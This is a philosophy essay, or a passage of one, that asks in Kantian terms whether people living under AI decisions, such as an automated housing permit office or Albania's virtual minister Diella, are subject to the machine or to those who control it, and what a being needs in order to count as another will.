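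Kant also writes in the note that even divine laws bind him only so far as he could have agreed to them. In Ian Johnston's translation, *On Perpetual Peace* (2012), he adds that neither equality nor freedom extends to our relationship with God, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about divine laws.

### The office that finds everyone the right home

Suppose the released permit office improves until it gives every resident the home that suits them best. The nurse still wants the flat near the hospital, but the office predicts that she will sleep better and see more of her sister across town, and assigns her a flat there. The office is right, and a year later she would not want to move.

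If the office has choice, it rules her as Kant's father rules his children. She can object to this without claiming a right to the flat near the hospital. A statute that gave priority to families with young children might also have sent her across town, but the residents could have agreed to it, and it would leave her free to decide what to do with the flat she got. For example, she might swap it with a willing neighbour who worked near her new home. The benevolent office blocks the swap whenever it expects either of them to be less happy afterwards, so she can swap only with its approval. If it had only told her which vacant flat would suit her best and let her accept or refuse, it would not have been her master.

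If the office is incapable of choice, everything that happens to the nurse is the same, including the blocked swap, but there is no despot. She lives as people do under a volcano whose ash makes their fields fertile in good years. Kant draws a similar line in *Theory and Practice* when he discusses people who end up worse off than others. The cause may be a person's own fault or circumstances for which he can blame nobody, and Kant distinguishes both from being held back by "the irresistible will of any outside party". An office without a will may be just as irresistible, but it counts as a circumstance. It isn't benevolent either, since it does not wish the nurse well, and she has her flat by luck.

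Sparrow's test depends on the same point. He says that people would be at the AI's mercy because it could harm them if it wanted to. A volcano can also harm the people living below it, but that does not make it their ruler, because it cannot want anything. Making the permit office cleverer or harder to switch off would increase what it can do to the residents, but would not show that it can want anything. On Kant's terms, Sparrow's conclusion that a friendly AI would still be our master holds only if the AI has choice, which he assumes.

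## The view that people are subject to whoever controls the AI

On the tool view of rule by AI, people who live under an AI system's decisions are subject to whoever uses it, because the system, however complicated, is only a means of carrying out the user's choices. Similarly, a farmer who fences off a public footpath constrains the people who walk there, even while he sleeps. They are subject to the farmer's choice, and the fence is only his means of carrying it out.

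Defenders of the tool view usually agree with Sparks and Jayaram that machines have no wills. But Sparks and Jayaram infer that using a machine removes a will from the decision, whereas the tool view holds that the will of the people who run the machine replaces that of the official who used to decide cases. The tool view could hold even if some machines do have wills. A plantation owner who rules his slaves through an overseer is still their master, even though the overseer has a will too.

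### From a fence to a system that nobody watches

Suppose the farmer replaces his fence with a guard dog that ignores his children and chases strangers. He did not decide that this particular walker should turn back, but he did decide that strangers should, and he keeps the dog because it turns them back. If the walker complains, the farmer cannot answer that he was indoors and the dog acted on its own, since nobody can attribute the chase to the dog.

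A landlord with nine hundred flats might be even further from the individual decision. He buys software that screens applicants, and he sees only the list of new tenants and the rent. He doesn't know that a certain woman applied, and he couldn't work out why the software refused her. (He may let his flats to whomever he likes, so the refusal need not wrong her, but the example concerns only whose refusal it is.) The refusal can still fit Kant's idea of choice, even though the landlord cannot be aware of bringing about a refusal he has never heard of, because his aim is more general. He wants to keep out applicants who look unlikely to pay, and he knows that running the software does this. A king who orders his guards to turn back everyone without a pass doesn't choose each refusal either, but his choice still stops a traveller at the gate.

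This reasoning covers only results that the user wants the system to produce. If a fault made the landlord's software refuse everyone with seven letters in their surname, those refusals would not serve his purposes. The applicants would still depend on him in another way, because he could correct the fault once he learned of it. The tool view therefore relies on the controller both using the system for a purpose and being able to change what it does. Usually both are true of a controller, but one can be true without the other.

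### Setting the aim, changing the rules and switching off

Suppose a town divides control of the AI that runs its permit office among three people. The mayor sets the AI's aim, an engineer can change the rules by which it pursues that aim, and a caretaker can switch it off.

Suppose an AI allocates a town's housing by rules the mayor has never seen. He tells it to keep the hospital staffed, and it gives a nurse the flat near her work. The next day he tells it to attract wealthy taxpayers, and she loses the flat. He would find it hard to single her out, but she is subject to him because he decides what the town's housing is for, and where she lives depends on that decision.

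The engineer has to respect the mayor's aim, but there are many ways to keep a hospital staffed. He could give priority to senior staff, to people on night shifts or to those with the longest journeys, and the nurse might qualify under one rule but not another. If he can overturn a single refusal, he can in effect make a rule for her alone. He has less say than the mayor over the system's purpose but more over what happens to her, so she is subject to him too.

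The caretaker's position is harder to judge. He cannot give the flat to the nurse or anyone else, and being able to remove an obstacle is different from imposing it. A man who could divert a flood by opening a sluice does not rule the valley if he leaves the sluice shut, though he may behave very badly. But the residents' locks depend on the permits, so the caretaker can threaten to switch the system off unless they do him favours, and Pettit lists credible threats as a form of interference. If he can also switch the system back on, he can stop it whenever it is about to house a family he dislikes.

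So the caretaker may well be a master of the town, but through his power to switch the system off, not through its housing decisions, which follow the mayor's aim and the engineer's rules. Those decisions express the caretaker's choice only if he also keeps the system running for some purpose of his own. On the tool view, then, a system's decisions count as someone's choice if that person sets its aim or changes its rules, but the power to switch it off is not enough by itself.

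Each of the three powers counts only if somebody can actually use it. Suppose the rules change only when twelve people turn twelve keys together. Twelve councillors who meet every week would control the system, but if the twelve are strangers who do not know that the others exist, it is hard to say that anyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar distinction from the political theorist Frank Lovett, who says that a "latent team" can dominate people, while a merely possible team cannot, because the latent team's members have already solved, or are about to solve, the problem of acting together.

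### What automation leaves in the deployers' hands

The philosopher Luise Müller (2023), in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, turns this point against the argument for automation. She starts from Kolodny's complaint about subordination. If algorithms alone decided who gets welfare, where police patrol and whom an employer dismisses, people would seem to be subordinate to nobody. Müller accepts that automation might improve government, since less discretion ideally makes decisions more predictable and less discriminatory. But she denies that it removes the hierarchy, because in her view algorithmic rules limit how deployers can use their power over other people without taking that power away.

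Sparks and Jayaram have a partial answer, because they endorse automation only where citizens can influence the people who deploy it. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that AI already threatens republican freedom, but he finds their position compatible with his own because of this condition. He cites their example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. Citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge decisions and the algorithm does not "simply transmit the will of its creators". In this example, the citizens' influence over the officials protects the borrowers. If the officials answered to nobody, they could use the same software to dominate borrowers, even though it has no will.

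In *Lecture I*, Seth Lazar (2024) explains how people exercise power through "algorithmic intermediaries". These are the software systems through which people deal with one another, such as social media, online marketplaces and the software that monitors warehouse workers. He uses "power" to mean the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. He writes that these systems do not "spring up from the ground like mushrooms". When he says that such a system has power over people, he usually means that it enables those who designed or deployed it to exercise that power.

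Lazar also shows why this power can be harder to escape than a law. People can break a law if they accept the risk of a penalty, but software can remove the option of disobeying. Meta could have told users of its virtual world Horizons not to grope one another's avatars, but it instead gave each avatar a boundary that others cannot cross. The permit office works the same way because its permits operate the locks. A resident who thinks the housing rules are unjust cannot move in without a permit and argue her case later, unless she breaks in.

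Lazar complicates the tool view as well. He says that an AI system itself exercises power when its decisions materially affect people in ways that its designers and deployers cannot foresee and control in advance. His example is Claude, a language model that Anthropic trained on a list of overlapping and conflicting principles with no ranking among them, which left much of the interpretation to the model. Lazar does not infer that such a system is morally responsible, and he says that it remains a tool by which some people exercise power over others. The two claims are compatible, as the overseer on the plantation shows. Showing that the permit office decides many things for itself would therefore not release the officials who run it from responsibility. Lazar adds in a note that relations between people and bots reduce "thus far" to relations among people, but that generative AI may change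 this.

### Patients and warehouse workers

In some real systems, different people hold the different powers. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Maas (2025) argues that the people who develop and deploy AI in sectors such as healthcare dominate its direct and indirect users. For example, a doctor who consults a diagnostic system would be a direct user, and her patient an indirect one. Maas gives three reasons. First, developers and deployers make decisions that users have to accept. Second, the systems' workings are often hard for anyone to inspect, which leaves gaps in accountability. Third, wider social structures strengthen developers and make it harder for everyone else to contest what developers do.

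The opacity of a black-box system can weaken a developer's control as well as conceal it. If nobody at the company can predict which patients its software will classify as urgent, the company is less able to decide who is classified that way. The company's power over the patient lies in choosing what the software will look for and in being able to change it. Opacity makes that power harder to check, as Maas says, but is not itself a power over the patient. The hospital may have chosen what to use the software for, and may be able to stop using it, but be unable to change it. The patient is then subject to the company in one respect and to the hospital in another, and each can truthfully say that it does not control everything. Maas doubts that explaining a system's outputs would solve this, and calls for changes to the legal and economic arrangements around the system.

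Workers under algorithmic management, such as warehouse workers whose hours an algorithm can cut, depend on their employers in a more familiar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that republicans usually reply to such examples by saying that agents dominate people through systems, which do not themselves dominate anyone. The philosopher Rafeeq Hasan, who rejects this position, calls it the "facilitation view". It fits the warehouse case well, because even if the employer did not write the packing quota, he asked for faster packing, tied wages to the result and could end that arrangement at any time. The company that sells the software may also hold some of the power to change the rules, and the packers may never have heard of it.

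An employer might object that he is no freer than his packers, because competitors use the same software and he would go bankrupt without it. The entry traces a version of this thought to Karl Marx, who on William Clare Roberts's reading held that market forces dominate people by compelling everyone to maximise profit. A follower of Ripstein would answer that the employer's competitors only change the world in which he acts, as Sam did when he opened a cheaper shop beside John's. Switching the software off might cost the employer a great deal, but he can still decide to do it. His packers have to follow its instructions hour by hour. He is right that a kinder employer might not be able to help them for long. That is a reason to change the terms on which all employers compete, but until those terms change, the packers are still subject to their employer.

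### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella ("sun") would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement. Diella was already the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's public services website. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for Information Society, a state body, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama expressed the no-will view when he promised that public tenders would be completely free of corruption. *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (Arab News, 2025) quotes him as saying that Diella "has no personal interests, she has no cousins", and he added that cousins are a big issue in Albania.

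The opposition leader, Sali Berisha, asked parliament, "Who will control Diella?" Legally, Rama will. Article 100 of Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), and Diella was not on the list of ministers that President Bajram Begaj approved. Instead, a clause in a presidential decree gave Rama "responsibility for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, as quoted by The Independent, and gave Diella no powers of its own. The president's office described this responsibility as a specific function assigned to the prime minister by Article 2 of the decree, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*. Tirana Times (2025) places the clause in Article 3 but also says that it makes Rama directly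 responsible.

Diella has probably never ruled anyone. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and the government had published nothing about its training data, its code or who supervised it. In a later video message, the avatar presented a new model of centralised procurement and said that the prime minister had asked it to be there. According to *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, it said its task was to "contribute" to the transformation of procurement. Most of the work it claimed credit for was helping people to use e-Albania. Diella is therefore weak evidence about life under an AI's decisions, but better evidence about the law, which called for a responsible human being even when the government had announced a machine.

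The Albanian case also shows how someone may have the power to stop a system without governing through it. The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government and Rama, saying she had agreed to be the portal's assistant, not a minister. An administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the main case to continue, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). The court could have stopped Diella by granting her request, but nobody would say the judges were governing through it.

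By September 2026, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported. Later that month, Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had been the first country to introduce such an "instrument" of artificial intelligence, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The tender-rigging allegation, even if true, would not show that anyone had misused Diella, but it does show why Diella's having no relatives to favour offers little protection, since the people who build and maintain it may have some. The Albanian political scientist Lutfi Dervishi had warned a year earlier that if someone set filters on what Diella must not see, it would only legitimise "old corruption with new software".

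### Rules made in advance

The best objection to the tool view is that it treats a general rule as if it were a personal command. Suppose the officials who run the permit office fixed its criteria two years before the nurse applied, awarding points for children, years on the waiting list and distance from work. None of the officials had heard of her, so they could not have chosen the criteria to spite her. A housing officer who decides her case when she applies can be swayed by her accent or her politics. With fixed criteria, she can count her points in advance and plan around them, and the same criteria apply to an official's own daughter. Kant's contrast between government by law and government by a ruler's own will relies on a similar difference. Automation seems to take the difference further than any statute could, because no clerk applies the rule to each case.

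The objection is right that a general rule takes some power away from the officials, as Müller concedes, but the officials who wrote the rule can rewrite it. They could add points for hospital staff tomorrow and remove those points once the nurse had given up her old flat. They could also write a rule that is general in form but fits only one person, such as a penalty for nurses on her ward with a sister across town. She can plan around the criteria only as long as the officials don't change them.

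Software also makes rules easier to rewrite. Lazar points out that a government usually has to introduce significant legal changes gradually, because laws work best when people know them and comply willingly. But a single person can change an algorithmic system that shapes the dealings of billions. His example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed so that it spread less politically polarising material. Many people may have welcomed that change, but they would have had no more say in one they hated.

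This reply cannot be the whole answer, because every legislature can change its laws, and it would be odd to conclude that all law is just the lawmakers' personal power. A Kantian has to ask whether the people who can change the rules act for themselves or in the name of everyone who lives under those rules, which depends on what makes authority public. How hard the rules are to change also matters. If the officials need a public vote and six months' notice to change the criteria, they can do much less to the nurse than if they need only a password. In both cases, though, the rule that decides where she lives, unlike the weather, was made by living people who can undo it.

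The officials of the controlled permit office have all the powers of the mayor, the engineer and the caretaker. They never saw the nurse's application, but the landlord never saw the applicants his software turned away either. Once she asks them for the flat, they also know about her case. If they tell her that the system has decided, they are choosing to let its decision stand. She is subject to their choice, as she would be if a clerk applied the same criteria by hand.

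This doesn't mean they wrong her. If they are entitled to make the town's housing rules, and the flat she wanted goes to a family with a stronger claim under those rules, she has lost it through a rightful decision. If they have adjusted the criteria to favour their friends, she can attribute that choice to them, and using software is no defence.

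## What a being must have to count as another whose choice can constrain

The officials who run the controlled permit office are human, so nobody doubts that their choice can constrain the nurse. It is much less clear whether the same is true of a system that nobody runs any more. Sparks and Jayaram deny that machines have wills, while Sparrow assumes that a superintelligence would have one. They could settle this disagreement only by agreeing on what a will requires. For a Kantian, the corresponding question is what a being must have to count as "another" in the innate right to independence from another's choice.

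Three standards have some support in Kant's writings. The ends standard requires only that the being pursue ends by means it chooses. The law standard requires that laws can bind it and that it can bind others in return. The transcendental standard requires transcendental freedom, the power to begin a series of events without being determined by earlier causes.

People's views about machines are unsettled, so it is better to compare the standards on other cases first. A hiker sleeps in a mountain hut and cannot leave in the morning. There could be several reasons. A wolf may be waiting outside. Her host may have become delirious during the night and locked her in. The company that owns the hut may be keeping the door shut until she pays for a second night she never booked. Or a devil may have the key and want her watch. She loses a day's walking in each case, but the standards differ on whether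 anyone has wronged her.

### Pursuing ends by chosen means

The ends standard stays close to the wording of the innate right and of Kant's definition of choice, neither of which mentions morality. It also fits his view that right does not depend on why people act, since a robber with no conscience constrains his victim as much as one who feels guilty.

A distinction between two senses of "external freedom" further supports the ends standard. The chapter in Brecher and Hirsch's collection that defends the narrow reading of "constraint" argues that Kant uses the term for both a capacity and a norm. The capacity is the power of choice directed at outer things, such as land, other people's bodies and their services. The norm is independence, which governs how people's choices may relate to each other. People can interfere with one another because they have the capacity, and the norm forbids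 some of the ways they might use it. A defender of the ends standard could say that any being with this capacity can do what the norm forbids, and so counts as another.

Animals pose a difficulty because they seem to have something very like choice. Kant describes life as a being's capacity to act in accordance with its representations, and a wolf that smells a hiker and waits by the door does this. He also grants animals "brute choice" (*arbitrium brutum*), which inclination alone determines, whereas pure reason can determine human choice. A hungry hiker can leave her host's bread alone because it is his, but a hungry wolf will leave it alone only if some other impulse, such as fear, is stronger.

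Kant limits right to relations between persons, so "another's choice" cannot cover choice of every kind. If it did, the wolf would be violating the hiker's innate right. A defender of the ends standard might answer that a wolf has no ends in the strict sense, because Kant defines an end as an object of free choice (6:384–385, quoted by Wright), whereas nature gives the wolf its aims. This answer excludes the wolf, but it means we can no longer apply the standard without deciding what makes a choice free, which was its main attraction. The other two standards are attempts to explain what makes a choice free.

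### Laws that bind in both directions

Kant calls a subject a person if actions can be imputed to it, and imputation presupposes that the subject has duties. In a table in the *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals* (6:241), he sorts the beings to whom humans might stand in a relation of right by whether they have rights and whether they have duties. He leaves three of the four possible combinations empty.

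Kant says we have no relation of right to beings with neither rights nor duties, because they are irrational and can put us under no obligation. He also leaves empty the category of beings with duties but no rights, because they would be human beings without personality, like slaves or bondsmen. Many legal systems in his time permitted slavery, but he holds that such laws do not create a relation of right. This fits badly with his acceptance elsewhere that a criminal may become another's mere tool (6:329–330). The third empty category is for God, a being with rights but no duties. Kant leaves it empty "in mere philosophy" because God is not an object of possible experience, and a real duty to someone requires a subject outside us who can impose it. He thinks the idea of such a being can still guide our inner morality.

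The only relation left is the one between human beings, in which each side has both rights and duties. This supports the law standard, because Kant sorts the candidates entirely by obligation, not by intelligence, power or skill in pursuing their ends. His table excludes both the wolf and God, the most powerful being imaginable.

The narrow reading of "constraint", as placing people under new obligations, leads to the same standard, since only a being that can bind others can do that. Brecher and Hirsch find a precedent in Gottfried Achenwall, whose textbook on natural law Kant used for his lectures. Achenwall defined liberty as independence from another's overlordship, which includes a capacity to oblige the person under it. However, kidnapping is not obviously a constraint in this sense, since a kidnapper gives his victim no law and puts her under no obligation. Defenders of the narrow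 reading can still say that he wrongs her under the universal principle of right, because his outward action impairs her freedom. But then the wrong requires only that he have a duty not to kidnap her, and his ability to bind her is irrelevant.

A being can therefore meet one half of the law standard without meeting the other. It can wrong someone only if it can have duties. To rule others as a legislature does, or as a landlord does when he sets terms for his tenants, it must also be able to put them under obligation.

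The capacity to have rights is a separate question. In *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, Christine Korsgaard reports that Kant calls animals "mere means" and "instruments", then argues from Kantian premises that we must regard them as ends in themselves and give them legal rights. In *The Claims of Animals and the Needs of Strangers*, she bases natural rights for animals on Kant's explanation of human rights. Animals would hold these rights against humanity as a whole, which she thinks of as an organised body capable of acting together. If she is right, Kant was wrong to put the wolf among beings with neither rights nor duties. But the wolf still owes the hiker nothing, so it would belong in the category Kant reserved for God, that of beings with rights but no duties. People could wrong the wolf, but it could not wrong them, and an argument that a being deserves protection does not show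 that it can constrain anyone.

Another chapter in the same collection, *External Freedom and Kantian Legal Philosophy* (2025), gives relations between parties an even larger role, arguing that legal obligations can rest on a relation between people before any institution has made a rule about it. One example is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case that many lawyers regard as the start of the modern law of negligence. Mrs Donoghue said she had become ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it. No established rule gave her a claim against the manufacturer, so the judges had to consider the relation between them. They did not consider her relation to the snail, which may have done more than anyone to make her ill but could not have owed her any care.

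A party can meet these conditions without being good. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:366), Kant says that even a nation of devils could set up a state, as long as they had understanding. Each devil wants laws for his own protection but would secretly like to exempt himself from them. They need a constitution under which their selfish aims check one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no evil intentions.

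A wolf that avoids a farmer's electric fence is not following a law. A devil, however, can read a statute, see that it covers a case its drafters never thought of, insist that his neighbours obey it, and look for a loophole for himself. If the law standard requires only this kind of understanding, devils meet it easily.

### The power to begin a series of events

The best evidence for the transcendental standard is Kant's remark at 6:239 that all moral laws, and therefore all rights and duties, arise from our freedom, which we know only through the moral imperative. An example in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:30) shows what he means. A prince threatens to execute a man for refusing to give false evidence against someone honourable. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could, because he is aware that he ought to.

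In the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant adds that the doctrine of duties should represent a human being according to his capacity for freedom, which is wholly supersensible, and so as a personality independent of physical determinations. On this evidence, right concerns beings that can start something new in the world, and anything that merely passes on the effects of earlier causes is a thing, however complicated.

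The transcendental standard is useless as a test, though. The man in Kant's example learns that he is free by recognising a command as addressed to himself. The hiker cannot recognise such a command on behalf of the hut company's manager. She can observe only his behaviour, which on Kant's theory has natural causes like everything else in experience. If she had to show that he was transcendentally free before complaining about the locked door, she could never complain about him or anyone else.

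Kant seems to have recognized that people have to act without waiting for this proof. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A802–803/B830–831), he says that experience can prove practical freedom, by which he means that sensuous impulses do not necessitate our choices. He adds that transcendental freedom is a speculative question, which we can set aside when we are asking what to do. He ties the two kinds of freedom more closely together in later works, so this passage does not settle his final view. But it does suggest that people can impute an action without first detecting transcendental freedom, even if that freedom is what makes imputation possible.

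The remark at 6:239 supports the same conclusion. If we know freedom only through the moral imperative, the sign that a being is free is that the imperative applies to it. Someone who holds the transcendental standard must therefore determine whether the being is subject to law, which is also the test under the law standard. The two standards would differ only for a being that behaved in every way like a subject of law but lacked transcendental freedom, and nobody could recognise such a being from the outside.

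### What a threat does to its victim

Ripstein's account of wrongs supports the ends standard in a different way. He says that a person who usurps another's powers decides what purposes the other person will pursue. If that is what constraint is, a being that constrains others must have purposes of its own for their powers to serve, and it may not need anything else.

Wright argues that threats do not work this way. In her example, a gunman threatens to shoot someone unless she dances, and she dances. Ripstein would say that the gunman has chosen for the victim, but she dances as a means to her own end, which is to avoid a bullet. She has not adopted the gunman's end, which is perhaps to amuse himself. Kant says at 6:381 that others can force me to perform actions that serve as means to an end, but that "only I myself can make something my end". A prouder person might refuse to dance and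 risk being shot.

Ripstein might reply that the gunman chooses his victim's action, even if he cannot choose her end. Wright answers with Kant's claim that every action has an end and that having an end is always an act of the agent's own freedom (6:384–385). If the victim shot a third person on the gunman's orders, she might say afterwards that she had no choice. Wright takes this to mean that she had no other way to save her life. This excuse may reduce her punishment, but she still chose to shoot.

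Wright's own view is that a threat wrongs people by wrongfully restricting their options. She thinks Ripstein cannot simply adopt this view, because he holds that one person may narrow another's options without wronging her, for example by buying the last of the milk. He would have to say which ways of narrowing options are wrongful, and his distinction between purposes and purposiveness was supposed to make that unnecessary.

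Wright's criticism is less effective against some of Ripstein's other examples. The patient whose dentist secretly fluoridates her teeth doesn't choose anything, and "usurping" seems a fair word for what the dentist does. But rulers govern mostly by attaching penalties to what people do and by closing off options, and Wright's description of people choosing between unpleasant options fits these cases better. It also fits the permit office, which leaves the nurse with a flat across town or none but does not make her want that flat.

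Wright's criticism also has a consequence for animals and things. A wolf at the door leaves the hiker to choose between staying inside and risking a bite, much as the gunman leaves his victim to choose between dancing and risking a bullet. A landslide leaves a driver to choose between taking a detour and staying at home. If animals and things can restrict people's options in the same way as a gunman, the restriction alone cannot explain why the gunman does wrong. At least part of the explanation must lie in the source of the restriction. This inference is not part of Wright's argument, but it is hard to avoid for anyone who accepts both her account of threats and Kant's view that nature wrongs no one.

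The source of a restriction cannot fully explain why it wrongs someone. Valentini discusses Ripstein's example of people who use force to free a kidnapper's victim. They restrict the kidnapper's options as deliberately as he restricted his victim's, but they do not wrong him, because she had a right to be free. Wright makes a similar point by varying the milk example. If the shop were the only place a customer could get fresh food, she might have a right to have milk available there, and then the shopper who took the last of it might wrong her.

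But whether a restriction breaches an entitlement depends on its source, because an entitlement is a claim against someone. If a fox got into the shop and spoiled the milk, the customer might still have a claim against the shopkeeper or the town, but she would have none against the fox. A restriction can breach an entitlement only if it comes from a being that can owe something. That favours the law standard over the ends standard, since a fox can have ends, such as getting the milk, without being able to owe anyone anything.

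### Whether right depends on morality

The kind of duty a being must be able to have depends on whether right is part of morality. If it is, every duty of right is a moral duty, and only beings subject to the moral law can wrong anyone. If right has some other basis, it might be enough that a being understands public laws and responds to the penalties for breaking them. Kant's readers disagree about which view he held.

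In *The Moral Foundation of Right* (2024), Paul Guyer argues that right depends on morality. He points out that the Doctrine of Right is the first half of a book called the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant's predecessors, including Achenwall, had treated enforceable duties as one class of moral duties. Kant usually says when he thinks he is making an important innovation, but he never suggests that he is departing from them here.

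Guyer also argues by elimination. Kant recognises only two kinds of practical reasoning, prudence and morality. Prudence aims at happiness, and Kant denies that making people happy is the state's business, so the duty to submit to a state must be a moral one. Guyer traces this duty to people's freedom to set their own ends, the value he thinks underlies all of Kant's ethics. Morality as a whole requires us to preserve and promote that freedom, while right requires only that we leave others as free to pursue their ends as we are to pursue ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes the categorical imperative, the supreme principle of Kant's ethics, as the highest principle of both halves of the book.

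On the other side, several scholars, including Allen Wood and Marcus Willaschek, have defended versions of what Guyer calls the "independence" thesis. They can point to Kant's distinction between juridical and ethical lawgiving. All lawgiving, Kant says, includes both a law that makes an action a duty and a motive for doing that action. In ethical lawgiving the motive must be duty itself, while juridical lawgiving allows other motives, especially aversion to penalties. A driver who stops at a red light only because there is a camera has met every requirement of right, but someone who did no more than that would seem to fall short of Kant's moral principle. These scholars can also point to the nation of devils, which can have a working state without any moral motives.

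However, this evidence mainly concerns motives. The driver may have a moral duty to stop even though she stops for a different reason. Kant says, for example, that keeping a promise is a duty of right even when nobody can enforce it, and that ethics then commands us to keep it from duty alone. The passage about devils likewise shows that selfish beings could make a state work, but not that they would owe one another obedience to its laws. The remark at 6:239 strongly supports Guyer, because Kant says there that the concept of right, as a ground for putting others under obligation, must be developed from the moral imperative. Guyer therefore has the stronger case about what Kant believed, though a present-day Kantian might still prefer the independent version.

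Those who accept that right is moral also disagree among themselves. *Two Conceptions of Freedom in Kant's Political Philosophy*, the chapter on outward freedom in Brecher and Hirsch's collection, gives an important place to autonomy, which means that a will is subject only to laws it gives itself. Obligations that come from someone else's choice seem to conflict with autonomy. According to the chapter, Kant tries to show that, under certain conditions, these obligations get their authority from a principle we give ourselves.

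*External Freedom and Kantian Legal Philosophy* instead follows Katrin Flikschuh in rejecting the common assumption that relations of right rest on a freedom that individuals already have. It treats the universal principle of right as a moral principle about the relations themselves. Starting from autonomy raises the question of whether a being could give itself laws. If relations come first, it matters more whether the being and people could owe things to each other.

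### Four mornings at the hut

The three standards can now be set against the four cases.

| What keeps the hiker inside | Does it pursue ends by chosen means? | Can laws bind it, and can it bind others? | Is it transcendentally free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wolf | Only loosely, since nature gives it its aims | No | No, because impulse determines its choice |
| A delirious host | Yes, on mad beliefs | Not while he is delirious | As a human being, presumably, but nobody could confirm it |
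| A company | Yes, through its members | Yes, through its members | Only its members are |
| A devil | Yes | Yes, if understanding the law is enough | Nobody knows |

The delirious host shows most clearly why the ends standard is too weak. He believes that the valley is on fire, so he locks the hiker in to save her and hides the key in the stove. He chooses means to his end as well as a sane person might, yet nobody would hold him answerable for locking her in. If he recovers at noon, understands what he has done and keeps the door locked because he enjoys the company, he wrongs her from that moment. His ability to pursue ends need not have changed, but the demand to open the door now applies to him as someone who can understand and meet it.

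He also poses a problem for Kant's table. He still has his rights, so the hiker may break a window to get out but may not shoot him as she might shoot the wolf. While delirious, he resembles a being with rights but no duties, and Kant considered only God for that place. The natural solution is to read the table as sorting beings by kind, not by their condition at a particular moment, so that an infant or a sleeping man belongs with other human beings. The moment does matter for wrongdoing, however, because an action can be imputed to someone only if he could answer for it when he acted.

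The transcendental standard is awkward to apply to the company. Companies make contracts, own huts and appear in court, but nobody supposes that a company has a supersensible power to begin a series of events. Yet Kant was willing to treat organised groups as persons. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:344), he calls the state a moral person and objects that annexing it like a piece of property turns it into a thing. A defender of the transcendental standard can say that the members' freedom is enough, since the company keeps the hiker in only because a manager refuses to unlock the door. That works for every company that has ever existed, because people have always had to act for them. But it also means that the company meets the standard only through its members' freedom, and would no longer meet it if its last member died.

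The devil is the hardest case because the answer depends on whether he recognises obligations. If he recognises that he ought to let the hiker go and keeps her anyway, he wrongs her on every standard, as a human captor would. But he may understand every law as a set of rules and penalties and have no sense that he ought to do anything. On Guyer's view of right, it is then doubtful that he has any duties, and the hiker might have to think of him as a very intelligent wolf. On the independence view, understanding public law is enough to make him answerable under it.

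Kant claims that nobody may bind others to more than they could bind him to in return, and the hiker can use this claim against the devil. If the devil writes out a contract for her watch, demands that she honour it and threatens to take her to court, he is claiming a right against her, and he cannot do that while denying that she has any against him. The wolf is not in that position, because it does not claim to be owed anything. This argument does not prove that the devil is subject to the moral law, but it gives her a reason to treat his demand and his refusal to unlock the door as acts of the same kind, both of which he must answer for.

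## Whether an AI system has choice in Kant's sense

The permit office partly resembles both the wolf and the devil at the mountain hut. Its aims came from outside it, as the wolf's came from nature, but it can also read a housing statute and apply it to a case the drafters never thought of, as a devil might. Kant wrote only about much simpler machines, and people who deny that an AI could have choice often start from those remarks.

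### The turnspit and the flute player

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant attacks the common idea that an action is free if its causes lie inside the agent (5:97). On that idea, a man leaves a party freely if he leaves because he is bored, but not if the host throws him out. Kant calls this merely psychological freedom. If people had no other kind, he says, it would be "nothing better than the freedom of a turnspit". A turnspit is a kitchen device that rotates meat over a fire, and a clockwork one turns by itself once a cook has wound it up.

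Kant's argument is about time. The man's boredom had causes, perhaps a bad night's sleep and a dull neighbour at dinner, and those had earlier causes. The past is no longer in his power when he has to act, so if the past determines what he does, his leaving isn't in his power either. This is true even though the last few causes were inside him and were thoughts rather than springs and wheels. Kant takes from Leibniz a distinction between a material automaton, moved by matter, and a spiritual one, moved by ideas, and he thinks that both belong to the mechanism of nature. He holds that morality requires transcendental freedom, which he describes here as independence from everything empirical, inner or outer.

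If the permit office has anything like ideas, it would be an automaton of the spiritual kind. It refuses the nurse because of how it represents her household and the others on the list. Those representations come from her application, its training and its earlier revisions, all of which are in the past by the time it refuses her. Adding randomness wouldn't make it free. In his essay in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022), Schönecker argues that even a quantum computer would not be free in Kant's sense, because a free being must determine itself by a law, and chance doesn't meet that requirement.

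However, Kant thinks people's pasts determine their actions too. He says that if we knew all of a man's motives and everything that could influence them, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse. As parts of nature, people are spiritual automata. Kant reconciles this with freedom by distinguishing a person as he appears in time from the same person as he is in himself, outside time. Everything a man does in time expresses a character for which he, as he is in himself, is responsible. Kant's evidence is conscience, since a man may explain a wrong he did as an oversight, or as the natural result of bad habits, and still reproach himself, provided he knows he was in his senses when he did it.

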